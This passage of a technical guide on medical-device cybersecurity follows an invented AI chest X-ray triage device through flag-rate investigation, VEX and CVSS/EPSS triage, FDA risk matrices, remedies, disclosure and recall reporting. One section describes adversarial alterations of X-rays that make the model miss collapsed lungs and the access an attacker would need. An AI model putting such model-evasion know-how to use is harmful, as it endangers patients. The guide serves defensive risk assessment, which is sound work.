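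Suppose 1% of the hospital's X-rays show a collapsed lung, and the device catches 97% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. About 19 of the roughly 80 expected flags would then be correct and 59 would be false. Even if the hospital stopped seeing collapsed lungs, the device would still flag about 60 images. Fewer collapsed lungs alone can't easily explain a fall to 50 flags, so false flags have probably become rarer too. A raised threshold or a general change in the images would reduce both correct and false flags.

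The analyst should first ask the hospital to preserve its logs, because a restart or an update could destroy evidence. These checks can then separate the likely causes:

| Check | New X-ray machine | Changed patient mix | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model file, program and threshold | Match the release | Match the release | Differ, if the attacker changed them |
| Fixed set of test images, run on the server | Usual scores | Usual scores | Different scores, if the model or threshold changed |
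| Flag rate for each X-ray machine | Falls on the new machine only | Falls wherever the patients changed | Depends on where the attacker is |
| Brightness and header fields | Change when the machine arrives | Little change for similar patients | May change slightly or not at all |
| Patients' ages and wards | Same | Different | Same |
| Received images against the originals | Identical | Identical | Differ, if someone altered them in transit |
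| Radiologists' diagnoses | As many collapsed lungs, more of them unflagged | Fewer collapsed lungs, or fewer conditions that resemble them | As many collapsed lungs, more of them unflagged |

The analyst should do the file check first because it takes minutes and would reveal the most serious cause. The analyst should also confirm that the device received every image, since a broken connection to the emergency department would leave out images from the patients most likely to have a collapsed lung.

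Suppose the files match and the test images get their usual scores. In the logs, 1,200 images came from the old machines, with 48 flags, and 800 came from a machine installed that month, with only two. The old machines' flag rate is still 4%, and at that rate the new one should have produced about 32 flags. The new machine is by far the most likely cause, and the device is nearly useless on its images, which is urgent even if there is no attacker. The analyst still can't rule out tampering inside the new machine, because that would also falsify its stored originals. X-raying the same test object on an old machine and the new one would help show whether the difference comes from ordinary image processing.

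The alert rate would probably never reveal a more careful attack. If someone suppressed the flags for five chosen patients, the total would fall from 80 to 75, well within the usual variation. To detect such an attack, the hospital would have to compare individual images with their originals, or investigate each collapsed lung that a radiologist found but the device did not flag.

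## Judging whether a new finding matters for the device

Databases, research papers and logs will give the analyst far more findings than an attacker could use against the device. The analyst can sort them by asking five questions in this order:

1. Does a supported version of the device contain the component?
2. Does the device use the flawed code?
3. Can an attacker reach that code in a normal hospital installation?
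4. What would happen to the patient?
5. Is anyone exploiting the flaw?

A clear "no" to any of the first three questions usually ends the review. This order also saves time, because the analyst can answer the first question from the SBOMs in minutes, while the fourth may need a meeting with doctors. If the manufacturer ended support for version 1.0 while 90 hospitals still ran it, the analyst should judge that version too, because ending support changes the manufacturer's commitments without limiting what an attacker can do.

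Answering the second question often requires a test. In the case of the October flaw, the sender of a DICOM file chooses the compression, so an attacker could choose the kind that Unpix handles. Even if hospitals never send compressed images, the developer can't assume that the device will never run Unpix. The analyst should send the receiver a compressed test image and see whether Unpix runs.

For the third question, a normal installation is one that follows the manufacturer's instructions, without the extra precautions the most careful hospital would add. If the instructions don't require a firewall, the analyst should assume there isn't one.

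A security analyst cannot answer the fourth question alone. Coley and Chase (2019), in *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices*, recommend a group that knows about security, the device's engineering, the systems it connects to, how hospitals use it, and the effects on patients' health.

### Recording the answers

In a VEX statement, the manufacturer gives each version of the device one of four statuses for a flaw, and "not affected" needs a reason. The labels below are common, but some formats, such as CycloneDX, use different words.

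| What the analyst found | VEX status and reason | Evidence for the vulnerability record |
|---|---|---|
| The review isn't finished | `under_investigation` | Who is checking, and by when |
| The version doesn't contain the component | `not_affected`, `component_not_present` | The SBOM searched |
| The component lacks the flawed part | `not_affected`, `vulnerable_code_not_present` | Build settings |
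| The device never runs the flawed code | `not_affected`, `vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path` | The test or code review |
| Attackers can't control what the code receives | `not_affected`, `vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary` | Where the input comes from |
| A built-in protection blocks the attack | `not_affected`, `inline_mitigations_already_exist` | How someone tested the protection |
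| An attacker can use the flaw | `affected`, with a recommended action | Harm to the patient, signs of exploitation, verdict |
| An update has removed the flaw | `fixed` | The version and its release date |

The last two questions don't change the status. A manufacturer would mark a version "affected" whether the flaw exposes a log file or could kill someone, so the reasoning about harm to patients has to go in the vulnerability record.

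A hospital's firewall doesn't justify a status of "not affected", because the hospital could remove the firewall. The manufacturer can mention the firewall in the recommended action instead. Wrongly declaring a device "not affected" is a serious mistake, because a hospital's scanner may use the VEX statement to hide the flaw, and then nobody there will look at it again.

For the October flaw, the manufacturer might mark versions 1.0 and 1.1 "under investigation" on 13 October and "affected" on 15 October (invented dates). Version 2.0 would be "not affected" from the start because it doesn't contain Unpix.

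### What CVSS, EPSS and the KEV catalog measure

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's technical severity from 0 to 10. The base score combines how easy the flaw is to exploit with the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems. In version 3.1, each answer has a fixed value. These are the answers for the October flaw:

| Metric | Answer | Value |
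|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability | High for each | 0.56 each |

If the direct damage stays within the server, the calculation is:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) ≈ 5.87

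The sum is 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8.

This calculation doesn't account for what the computer does for a patient. A flaw that only lets an outsider crash the DICOM receiver would score 7.5, as would a similar flaw that stops a ventilator, or a flaw that only exposes patient records. CVSS 4.0 has an optional way to record that someone could be hurt, but it doesn't distinguish a serious injury from a death.

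Coley and Chase wrote their rubric at the research organization MITRE, under contract to the FDA, to make CVSS scores for medical devices more consistent. The FDA has qualified it as a tool for manufacturers. It applies to CVSS 3.0, and the analyst uses it by answering questions about the device. For example, if an attacker could change specific diagnostic details, the integrity impact is "high". If the analyst doesn't know an answer, they assume the worst case.

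Some answers also get the label PIPS, for "potential impact to patient safety". The label doesn't change the score, but it signals that the flaw may need a separate analysis of harm. Coley and Chase acknowledge that they had no clear way to treat data that harms nobody directly but helps an attacker plan something worse. This gap matters for connected devices, and the flaw in the insulin user's phone is an example of it.

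The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a CVE in the next 30 days. It also gives a percentile, which people sometimes mistake for the probability. In an example from GitHub (2024), a flaw has a 90.5% chance of being exploited and is at the 95th percentile, so 95% of other flaws are less likely to be exploited. Small probabilities add up over time, and a flaw with a steady 1% chance every 30 days would have about an 11% chance over a year.

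The developers of EPSS released version 5 on 15 June 2026. In Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, they describe it as a 23% improvement. An analyst should record the version and date with each score, because a new model can change the score even if the flaw hasn't changed.

EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw anywhere in the world, and CISA's KEV catalog lists flaws they have already exploited somewhere. Neither covers how an attack would affect a patient. The catalog also misses many exploited flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that attackers exploited 61 newly listed flaws on vulnerable computers the company had set up as decoys, and that CISA had added only 12 of those flaws to the catalog.

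### The FDA's matrix

The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) brings the patient into the decision. It recommends judging a flaw by its exploitability and by the severity of harm if someone exploits it, which has five levels:

- **Negligible:** inconvenience or temporary discomfort.
- **Minor:** temporary injury that needs no professional treatment.
- **Serious:** injury that needs professional treatment.
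- **Critical:** permanent impairment or a life-threatening injury.
- **Catastrophic:** death.

The manufacturer then decides whether the remaining risk is controlled (acceptable) or uncontrolled. The FDA admits that some cases will be unclear but still wants one verdict or the other. It offers its matrix only as an example, and expects manufacturers to define a process that suits their product. The maker of the invented device might use this one (the cells are invented):

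| Exploitability | Negligible | Minor | Serious | Critical | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Controlled | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled |
| Medium | Controlled | Controlled | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled |
| Low | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled | Uncontrolled |

The FDA suggests CVSS for rating exploitability, since it is very hard to estimate the probability of an attack. But the full score includes the damage to data and systems, so a flaw could look easy to exploit just because it does a lot of damage. It is better to use only the exploitability part of the score, which has a maximum of 3.9. The invented manufacturer counts anything above 3.0 as high and anything below 1.5 as low. It raises the rating by one level if attackers are using the flaw or someone has published a working exploit. It never lowers the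 rating on the grounds that no attacks are known.

A single design feature can determine whether a vulnerability's risk is considered controlled. In two of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer learns that its device has unused communication ports open. One device blocks unauthorized remote changes to its firmware, so an attacker would need physical access, and the risk is controlled. The other lacks this protection, and its risk is uncontrolled even though the manufacturer knows of no injuries.

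Another example is a database flaw that lets an intruder read patients' information but not change it. The FDA treats this risk as controlled because it doesn't count a loss of privacy as patient harm. Privacy law may still require the manufacturer or the hospital to act.

The FDA's current copy of this guidance still has the text of 28 December 2016, with an added notice about the quality-system rule that took effect on 2 February 2026. A list in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), which runs to February, includes no later guidance devoted to devices already on the market. The text is dated, since it recommends CVSS 3.0 and predates section 524B by six years. But the FDA's definition of "uncontrolled risks" still matters because Congress used the term in that section without defining it there.

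### Three findings for the invented device

The table gives the results for three findings. The EPSS score and the absence of attacks on Unpix are invented.

| | PyTorch model loading | October flaw in the DICOM receiver | Altered chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions examined | 1.0, 1.1, 2.0 | 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0, 1.1, 2.0 |
| CVSS in the worst case | 9.8 | 9.8 | None |
| CVSS for this device | 6.7 | 9.8 | None |
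| EPSS | Not needed for the verdict | 0.5% | None |
| Known attacks | PyTorch isn't among the AI products VulnCheck lists as exploited in early 2026 | None | No catalog covers them |
| Exploitability | Low | High | Low at 380 hospitals, medium at 20 |
| Severity of harm | Critical | Critical | Critical |
| Risk | Controlled | Uncontrolled | Controlled at 380 hospitals, uncontrolled at 20 |
| VEX status | `not_affected` | `affected` | None |

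All three risks have the same severity because the likely harm in each is a delay in treating a collapsed lung, which can be life-threatening. The manufacturer's doctors might choose "critical" over "catastrophic" because radiologists still read every X-ray, and patients who are getting worse quickly usually have symptoms that staff can see. The doctors should write down their reasons, because the choice is debatable and "catastrophic" would make all three risks uncontrolled at every affected hospital.

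#### Loading only signed model files

Suppose that all three versions of the device contain the PyTorch flaw, that the manufacturer signs every model file, and that the device checks the signature before PyTorch opens the file. (The signature check is invented.)

The device contains the flawed code and uses it each time it starts, but an attacker can't easily get a malicious file to it. An intruder with an ordinary account on the server might put one in the model folder, but the device would check the file and refuse to open it. An administrator could disable the check, but someone with those rights already controls the server and gains nothing from the flaw. If the analyst rescores the flaw as needing local access and high privileges, its exploitability score falls from 3.9 to 0.8 and its total score from 9.8 to 6.7.

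The VEX reason is `inline_mitigations_already_exist`, which is valid only if attackers can't bypass the protection and users can't turn it off. The analyst should test both conditions. For example, the device might check the file and then read it from the disk again, which would give an intruder time to swap it in between. The device may also have a service mode that skips the check.

If the check passes these tests, the risk is controlled. The manufacturer should still install a corrected PyTorch in a routine update, because the check is now the server's only protection against the flaw. The manufacturer's training computers need a separate entry, because the developers started from a public image model and the manufacturer's signature couldn't have protected them when they opened that file.

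#### A DICOM receiver that the hospital network can reach

Versions 1.0 and 1.1 contain Unpix, and the compressed test image shows that the receiver runs it. Any computer on the hospital network can send the receiver a file. An intruder who took over the server could suppress the flags for every patient or use it to attack other equipment. The FDA's definition of an exploit includes using a device to attack connected systems.

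The risk is uncontrolled at all 260 hospitals that run these versions. The low EPSS score doesn't change this, because it estimates how likely an attack is this month, while the matrix depends on how easy an attack would be.

Coley and Chase warn against reducing the base score because a hospital's firewall lets only the PACS contact the receiver, since CVSS counts a hospital's internal network as a network. An analyst can calculate a separate score for that hospital. If the attacker has to be on the same part of the network, exploitability falls to 2.8, which is medium, and the score falls to 8.8, but the risk is still uncontrolled. The firewall may not help much, because the PACS could forward a malformed file that an attacker had sent to it.

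In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer controls a similar risk by telling hospitals to disconnect the device from the network until a patch is ready. Disconnecting the invented device would amount to switching it off, because it would receive no images. Radiologists would then read X-rays in the order they used before they had the software.

#### Altered X-rays that mislead similar models

Suppose a new paper shows that faint changes to chest X-rays make a DenseNet-121 model miss most collapsed lungs. The manufacturer tries the method on its own three models. The share of collapsed lungs they catch falls from 97% to 41% if the attacker has a copy of the model, and to 88% if the attacker has to practise on a similar one. (The paper and the numbers are invented.)

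Since CVSS doesn't cover a weakness like this, the analyst has to rate its exploitability another way:

- **What access does the attacker need?** The attacker has to change the image before it reaches the model, so they need control of the X-ray machine, the PACS or the connection between them.
- **What do they need to know about the model?** The attack works far better with a copy of it. That is only a modest obstacle, since there is one on the server at each of the 400 hospitals.
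- **Does a doctor read the image anyway?** A radiologist does, and the collapsed lung is still visible because the changes are so faint. The patient loses the early warning but not the diagnosis. The severity could be higher for a device that sets insulin doses without a doctor's check.
- **Does a component vulnerability supply the access?** The analyst should search the vulnerability record for open flaws in the X-ray machines and the PACS, and count unencrypted image connections as well.

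The last question matters most here. In an invented example, 380 of 400 hospitals encrypt all their image connections and have no known open flaw in the equipment that handles the images. An attacker there would first have to find a new way in, so exploitability is low and the risk is controlled. The other 20 hospitals send images unencrypted, and anyone who gets onto their network could alter an X-ray, so exploitability is medium and the risk is uncontrolled. If the manufacturer doesn't know which hospitals encrypt their connections, it should assume that none do.

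A CVSS score would not reflect this combination even if CVSS covered models. Coley and Chase tell analysts to score each flaw without counting other flaws that an attacker might use first. The vulnerability record should therefore link the entry for the model weakness to the entries for any flaws that give an attacker access.

Encrypting the connections at the 20 hospitals would also stop an attacker from swapping one patient's X-ray for another's in transit, which retraining the model would not do.

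The manufacturer can give the weakness its own number, but a VEX statement using that number would be of little use because hospitals' scanners wouldn't recognize it. An ordinary notice to the 20 hospitals would work better.

### Ranking by severity or by exploitation

A manufacturer with several open flaws has to decide which to fix first, and a hospital may have thousands. A common rule is to start with the highest CVSS scores, but critics say attackers never use most of those flaws. Heaton (2026), in *99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone*, counted 54,012 vulnerabilities with scores of 9.0 or more and found evidence of exploitation for only 626, or 1.2%. The rule also misses some flaws that attackers do use, since 188 of 1,733 exploited flaws scored below 7.0, a common threshold for patching.

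The scores are still of some use, however. Flaws that scored 9.0 or more made up about 13% of the 400,837 that Heaton analysed, but 36% of the exploited ones.

The best-known argument for ranking flaws by exploitation rests on VulnCheck's figure of about 1.4%. In the first half of 2026, the company found 495 newly exploited flaws, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in those six months. Many of the 495 had been published earlier, so the figure is not exactly the share of new flaws that attackers exploited. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports a more direct figure from the company for 2025, when attackers exploited 422 of more than 40,000 new flaws. By either figure, a team that fixed only the exploited flaws would have far less to do.

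The main objection is that evidence of exploitation can come too late, particularly as the median time to exploitation has fallen to 80 days and AI may shorten it further. In VulnCheck's data, attackers had used 116 of the 495 flaws by the day of publication and another 75 within a month. Suppose the manufacturer of the invented device needs 60 days to build and test a patch, and hospitals need another 30 to install it. If the manufacturer waits for evidence of exploitation before starting work, hospitals will be exposed for 90 days after attacks become known.

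VulnCheck's mid-year conclusion that the evidence didn't justify the alarm about AI now looks premature. It was based on data showing that publications had risen 45% from the previous half-year, but newly exploited flaws only 10%. Cornelißen reports 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026 by 13 November. If the two counts are comparable, VulnCheck added more than 190 a month after June, compared with about 83 a month before.

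A lack of known attacks also means less for the invented device than for a web server, because attacks on a DICOM receiver deep inside a hospital network are much less likely to appear in data like VulnCheck's. A third of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's half-year data were in software for managing websites, and the six organizations that most often reported an attack first include two WordPress security companies but no medical one.

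CISA's June directive combines the two approaches by weighing known attacks together with exposure and potential damage. It replaced two older directives (ExecutiveGov). In the most serious cases, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether an intruder has already used it (Cornelißen). Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* quotes CISA's acting director urging organizations outside the federal government to do the same. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, requires its providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December. The company that hosts the language model for version 3.0 may be one of these providers.

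*What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026), by Microsoft researchers, recommends a similar mix of likelihood, exposure and potential damage. Neither set of criteria mentions patients, because both are for organizations that protect computers in general.

Evidence of exploitation is probably the better guide for a hospital with thousands of flaws and too few staff, but a device manufacturer may have only a handful left after the first three questions. It should fix uncontrolled risks first, starting with those that could cause the most severe harm, and use known attacks and EPSS to choose between similar ones. Known attacks can move a flaw up the list, but an uncontrolled risk shouldn't wait for the next routine update just because no attacks are known.

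### Reopening a closed decision

The FDA recommends that manufacturers also assess the future impact of flaws that pose no apparent risk to patients now. Attackers can start exploiting a flaw years after it becomes public. Of the 495 newly exploited flaws in VulnCheck's data, 148 had been public for more than a year and 55 for more than four.

When the analyst closes an entry, it helps to write down what would reopen it, while the reasons are still fresh:

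| Decision | Reopen if |
|---|---|
| PyTorch flaw: controlled, because the device opens only signed files | Someone steals the signing key, finds a way round the check or breaks the signature algorithm; a new version loads models differently |
| October flaw: version 2.0 not affected, because it doesn't contain Unpix | A new SBOM or a scan of an installed server shows Unpix, perhaps inside another library; the CVE entry adds the library that version 2.0 uses instead |
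| Altered X-rays: controlled at 380 hospitals, because attackers have no known way to change the images | One of the hospitals turns off encryption or connects an outside clinic; a flaw appears in its PACS or X-ray machines; a new attack needs less access; radiologists start treating unmarked X-rays as cleared |

Software can detect some of these events, such as a new SBOM, a changed CVE entry or an addition to the KEV catalog. It can't easily detect a change in radiologists' habits, so someone has to ask the hospitals about that, perhaps once a year. The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on weaknesses in cryptography isn't enough to reopen the PyTorch decision, because it doesn't name an algorithm. If the companies later name the algorithm that protects the model files, the analyst should reopen the decision the same day.

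A reopened entry should keep the old decision, with its date and reasons, so that an auditor can see what the analyst knew at the time. If the status changes, the manufacturer also has to issue a new VEX statement promptly, because hospitals' scanners may keep hiding the flaw until they receive it.

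## Fixing, disclosing and reporting

Manufacturers must reduce every uncontrolled risk, and the FDA wants them to do so as quickly as possible. Patching the faulty code is seldom the fastest remedy.

### Choosing a remedy

A patch permanently removes a component vulnerability. For the October flaw, the manufacturer would release new builds of versions 1.0 and 1.1 with Unpix 2.3.4, the corrected library. Building and testing them takes weeks.

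A compensating control is a protection that hospitals use until a fix is available or in place of one, and it can start working within days. Before one DICOM program sends an image to another, the two agree on a format, and the receiver can decline compressed images. Suppose the invented device has a setting that makes it decline them. If a hospital turns this on, the PACS sends uncompressed images and the device never runs Unpix. The risk is then controlled, provided the analyst has confirmed that the device also rejects a compressed file from a sender that ignores the agreement.

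The setting can leave an X-ray unflagged, because a PACS that can't convert an image won't send it. The FDA warns that a control should not introduce more risk than the vulnerability did. It also asks manufacturers to consider how much expertise people need to apply the control properly.

Withdrawing a device makes sense if no control works and patients can do without it for a while. A hospital could switch off the hypothetical device for a month, since radiologists would still read every X-ray, but it couldn't switch off a machine that keeps a patient's blood circulating.

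To fix a weakness in the model, the manufacturer can retrain it on altered images with correct labels, which helps every hospital that installs the new version. But retraining is slow, may make the model less accurate on ordinary X-rays, and protects mainly against the kinds of alteration it was trained on. Input checks are quicker to add. Software can reject images with unusual pixel statistics, although an attacker who has a copy of that software can test altered images on it beforehand. Checking a digital signature from the X-ray machine avoids this problem, but doesn't help if the attacker controls the machine. For the 20 hospitals that send images unencrypted, encrypting the connection is probably the best first step.

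Fixing a training tool may leave damage in the model. Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026) describes a flaw in MONAI Label, a program for labelling medical images, that lets someone write files anywhere on the server without logging in. CISA has added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, and upgrading to version 0.8.8 fixes it. If a manufacturer had labelled its X-rays with an affected version, the upgrade would stop further intrusions through this flaw, but a model trained on altered labels would still be wrong. The manufacturer would also have to compare its labels with an old backup and retrain the model if they differed.

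### How a new library can change a model's output

Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of a calculation can change its result. This happens in the 32-bit format that many neural networks use:

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

The format cannot store −99,999,999 exactly, so in the second line the computer rounds it to −100,000,000. A neural network adds up a vast number of products for each image, and a new release of PyTorch may add them in a different order. PyTorch's developers warn in their documentation that results may differ between releases. A new version of an image library can cause larger differences, for instance if it blends neighbouring pixels differently when it shrinks an image.

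Most of these differences are tiny and matter only near the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, an X-ray whose score moves from 0.4999 to 0.5001 gains a flag. But a bug or a changed default setting can shift every score, so the manufacturer should compare the old and new builds before release:

1. Run the old build twice on the same images to see how much scores vary when nothing has changed.
2. Run both builds on archived X-rays from every model of X-ray machine and in every compression format, with extra images that score near the threshold.
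3. Compare the unpacked pixels, the prepared image, the score and the flag, against limits set in advance. If the compression is lossless, the unpacked pixels must be identical.
4. Have a radiologist review every image whose flag changed.
5. Repeat the comparison on each type of processor that hospitals use.
6. Send the new build the malformed file and confirm that the attack fails.

The last step matters because the FDA expects validation to show that a fix works as well as that it creates no new risks.

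If none of 20,000 randomly chosen X-rays changes its flag, the true rate of changes could still be as high as about 3 in 20,000, or 0.015%, at the 95% confidence level. If the 260 hospitals each take 2,000 X-rays a month (another invented figure), up to 78 flags could change each month. Most would probably be borderline cases, so the test needs extra images near the threshold.

### When a retrained model needs FDA review

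Under US rules, a manufacturer needs a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In its 2017 guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change*, the FDA generally exempts changes that strengthen cybersecurity and have no other effect on the device. The Unpix patch should qualify if the comparison finds no meaningful difference.

Retraining is unlikely to qualify, even if its only purpose is security, because the new model will score ordinary X-rays differently. The manufacturer then has to judge whether the difference could significantly affect how well the device finds collapsed lungs, and document its reasons if it decides not to submit.

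A predetermined change control plan can avoid the need for a new submission. Congress authorized these plans in December 2022, in section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorizes it, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without another review. For AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommends that the plan contain:

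- a description of each planned change;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

For the invented device, a plan might allow retraining on altered X-rays if the new model still detects at least 96% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags no more than 4% of other images. A model that detected only 95% would fall outside the plan, however well it resisted attacks. A model that also detected pneumonia would fall outside it too, because the device would then have a new intended use.

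The plan has to exist before the manufacturer needs it. If version 2.0 has no plan, adding one requires a new submission. A plan written today also may not cover the remedy for a new kind of attack. The best time to include security retraining in the plan is while preparing the submission for version 3.0.

### From a private report to a public advisory

In coordinated disclosure, the manufacturer acknowledges a researcher's private report within a stated time, reproduces the flaw, works out which versions it affects and agrees on a publication date. If the flaw is in the manufacturer's own code, the manufacturer asks a CVE Numbering Authority for an identifier. CISA can assign one if the manufacturer has no authority of its own. For a flaw in the Unpix library, the manufacturer should use the existing CVE, because a second identifier would make one flaw look like two.

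A researcher can also report flaws through CISA. According to HIPAA Journal, Piotr Kijewski of the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organization, did so after finding flaws in INFINITT PACS that let an attacker upload files to the server. INFINITT fixed them in version 3.0.11.5 BN10. The company said that a related product, ULite, was unaffected on its own but needed the patch when it ran as part of the PACS. An advisory has to include details like this, or a hospital that runs ULite as part of the PACS may conclude that its system is safe.

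Some advisories can offer a remedy that hospitals can apply the same day. SecurityWeek reports that versions of the DICOM server Orthanc before 1.5.8 did not require a password by default when someone enabled remote access. One researcher had seen 615 Orthanc servers exposed to the internet, though not all of them necessarily had this flaw. An administrator can turn on the password check without waiting for an upgrade, so the advisory should put that instruction first.

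Manufacturers usually try to publish an advisory and a fix together. With the October flaw, however, attackers could read about Unpix from the first day, so holding the advisory until the fix was ready would only delay hospitals' precautions. The advisory should give the affected versions, the possible harm to patients, the interim control and the expected date of the fix.

It also has to reach the people who can act on it. GE HealthCare addressed its *Important Security Notice for Centricity Universal Viewer* to nine groups of hospital staff, including radiology managers, the PACS administrator, the IT director and the head of biomedical engineering. For the October flaw, the PACS administrator would have to change the setting, and the head of radiology would need to know that some X-rays might get no flag.

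### Reporting to the authorities

A US manufacturer normally has 10 working days from starting a correction that reduces a risk to health to report it to the FDA, under part 806 of the agency's regulations. Routine updates for controlled risks generally need no report. For uncontrolled risks, the FDA stated in its 2016 guidance that it does not intend to enforce the requirement if the manufacturer meets four conditions:

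1. It knows of no deaths or serious adverse events associated with the vulnerability.
2. Within 30 days of learning of the vulnerability, it tells customers, identifies interim controls and develops a plan to make the risk acceptable.
3. Within 60 days, it fixes the vulnerability, validates the change and distributes the fix. In some cases a compensating control can serve as the long-term solution.
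4. It actively participates in an information-sharing organization such as Health-ISAC, and sends it any notices to customers.

To meet the fourth condition, the manufacturer must share vulnerability information and have a documented process for acting on what it receives, not just pay a membership fee. In one of the FDA's examples, the maker of an implanted heart device sends out an emergency patch within 60 days but must still report the patch because the company isn't an active member.

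The exemption is also awkward to rely on, because a manufacturer has to decide whether to report well before it knows if it will meet the 60-day limit. A manufacturer that doubts it will meet the limit would be wise to report anyway.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent exemption. Article 87 requires manufacturers to report any "field safety corrective action", a step to prevent or reduce the risk of a serious incident. The October patch would count even without an attack, because a delay in treating a collapsed lung could seriously harm a patient. If the manufacturer sells the same device in the EU, it must report the correction even if it starts in the United States.

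| Event | Report to the FDA | Report to EU authorities |
|---|---|---|
| The device may have contributed to a death or serious injury | Within 30 calendar days | Within 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health; 15 days for other serious incidents |
| A serious public health danger that needs urgent action | Within 5 working days | Within 2 days |
| A correction before anyone is hurt | Within 10 working days of starting it, unless the four conditions apply | Without undue delay, and normally before starting it |

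The EU's NIS2 Directive separately requires medium-sized and large device manufacturers to report significant incidents, which can include an attack on the manufacturer's own network, such as its update server. They have to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

Failing to deal with known flaws can also lead to claims of fraud. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* describes a settlement between the US Justice Department and Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing equipment. A whistleblower alleged that Illumina had ignored vulnerabilities in its products and, as a result, made misrepresentations under federal grants and contracts. The case relied on the FDA's older quality rules rather than section 524B, so a product that predates the statute may still face such claims.

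### A timeline for the October flaw

The FDA's deadlines run from the day the manufacturer learns of the flaw, which is day 0 in this table. The steps and their dates are invented.

| Date | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October 2026 | | Unpix's maintainers publish the patch and a CVE entry |
| 13 October | 0 | A package search finds the flaw; the analyst opens an entry and marks versions 1.0 and 1.1 "under investigation" |
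| 15 October | 2 | A test shows that the receiver runs Unpix; the analyst marks both versions "affected" |
| 19 October | 6 | The manufacturer reports the planned correction to EU authorities, if it sells the device there |
| 20 October | 7 | It tells all 260 hospitals to refuse compressed images, and sends Health-ISAC a copy |
| 3 November | 21 | Last day to report the correction to the FDA, if the manufacturer doubts it can meet the 60-day limit |
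| 12 November | 30 | The FDA's limit for telling customers |
| 27 November | 45 | The old and new builds pass the comparison test |
| 11 December | 59 | The manufacturer releases versions 1.0.1 and 1.1.1, marks them "fixed" and writes to the hospitals again |
| 12 December | 60 | The FDA's limit for distributing the fix |
| 11 March 2027 | 149 | 221 of the 260 hospitals have confirmed installation |

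This schedule leaves one day to spare. If the comparison test had found a changed score that took a week to explain, the manufacturer would have missed the limit. The setting that hospitals received on day 7 protects patients much sooner than the patch does, if the hospitals switch it on.

### Recent security recalls

Five recent recalls show how manufacturers handle such problems. The unit totals for the Edan monitors and the two GE HealthCare products cover only the models or versions named.

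| Product | Manufacturer told customers | FDA published | Units | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impella heart pump controller | 1 October 2025 | 10 October 2025 | More than 100,000 | Disconnect from the network; security updates to follow |
| Edan iM3, iM3s-series and iM8-series patient monitors | 24 October 2025 | 22 January 2026 (iM3s series) | 15,264 | Change a network address; correct the manual |
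| Centricity Universal Viewer 5.0 and 7.0 | 30 January 2026 | 16 March 2026 | 1,608 | Use the hospital's network accounts; free correction to follow |
| Revolution Apex and Ascend CT scanners | 26 March 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 49 | Disable one login route; software update to follow |
| IntelePACS image archive | Not reported | By 9 November 2026 | Not reported | Restrict access; patches to follow |

The Impella recall is the only one of the five in the FDA's most serious class. According to the FDA's *Alert*, an intruder could take control of the device or stop the pump that supports the patient's heart. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces recall for Johnson & Johnson devices due to cybersecurity risk* reports that the manufacturer found the flaws in an internal assessment. The unit count also comes from that article. The controller works without a network, so hospitals could disconnect it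 and keep treating patients. They also had to restrict physical access, because disconnecting the controller wouldn't stop an intruder at the bedside.

The Edan recall began after the FDA wrote to the company. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall EDAN* (2026) reports that the manual and the factory settings used a public internet address where the hospital should have entered one of its own. The record covers 136 monitors in the iM3s series. PlainRecalls, a site that copies FDA data, lists 11,987 iM3 monitors, as well as 3,141 monitors in the iM8 series that were recalled for the same reason. No patch was necessary, but someone had to check the settings of every monitor in use.

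GE HealthCare's Centricity viewer could expose users' login details on the workstation. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Centricity Universal Viewer 6.0* (2026) lists 40 units of version 5.0, and Iversen's *FDA classifies GE HealthCare imaging software correction as Class II recall* (2026) lists 1,568 of version 7.0. HIPAA Journal reports that version 6.0 is also affected. GE HealthCare told Iversen that an attacker would need physical access to the workstation. Less than a year earlier, the company had begun another recall over exposed service logins in the same viewer and three related products (*FDA recall Z-1486-2025*). An auditor might ask whether the company searched for similar mistakes after the earlier recall.

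The flaw in the CT scanner recall involves AW Server, a separate system used with the scanners. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Revolution Apex* (2026) covers 24 scanners, and the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Revolution Ascend* (2026) adds 25 under the same event. Staff can still log in in other ways while they wait for the update. Iversen (2026), in *GE HealthCare recalls 24 Revolution Apex CT systems over cybersecurity vulnerability*, quotes the company as saying it had received no reports of injuries or unauthorized access to patient data.

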